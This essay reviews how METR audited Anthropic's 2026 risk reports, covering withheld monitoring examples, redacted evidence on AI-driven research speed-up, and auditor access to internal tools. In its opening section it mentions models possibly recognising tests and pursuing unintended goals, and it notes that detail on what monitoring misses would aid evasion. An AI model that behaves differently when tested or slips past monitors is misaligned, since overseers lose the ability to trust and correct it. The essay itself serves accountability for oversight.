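Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's tests of its internal monitoring and lists among their limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), used a fuller internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

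The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, though this did not reverse their overall verdict. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a description of what monitoring misses would help anyone who wants to evade it. But the published examples were a selected sample, and they made the monitoring look better than the full set did.

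The reviewers couldn't draw their own sample, because the review was based entirely on the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

Even a reader who depends on the company's documents can catch errors. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. The survey was also small, so it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the evidence presented, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Other problems can go unnoticed for a long time. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a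 classifier for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. A record of the dates and traffic each classifier covered might have revealed it sooner.

When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could edit the summary. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Auditors with this kind of access could draw their own samples.

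Publishing what they find is harder. In November, METR released a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a review of the matching section of the August report. In the public version of that section, Anthropic had said the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

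Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. The table lets readers see which conclusions depend on redacted evidence that they can't check.
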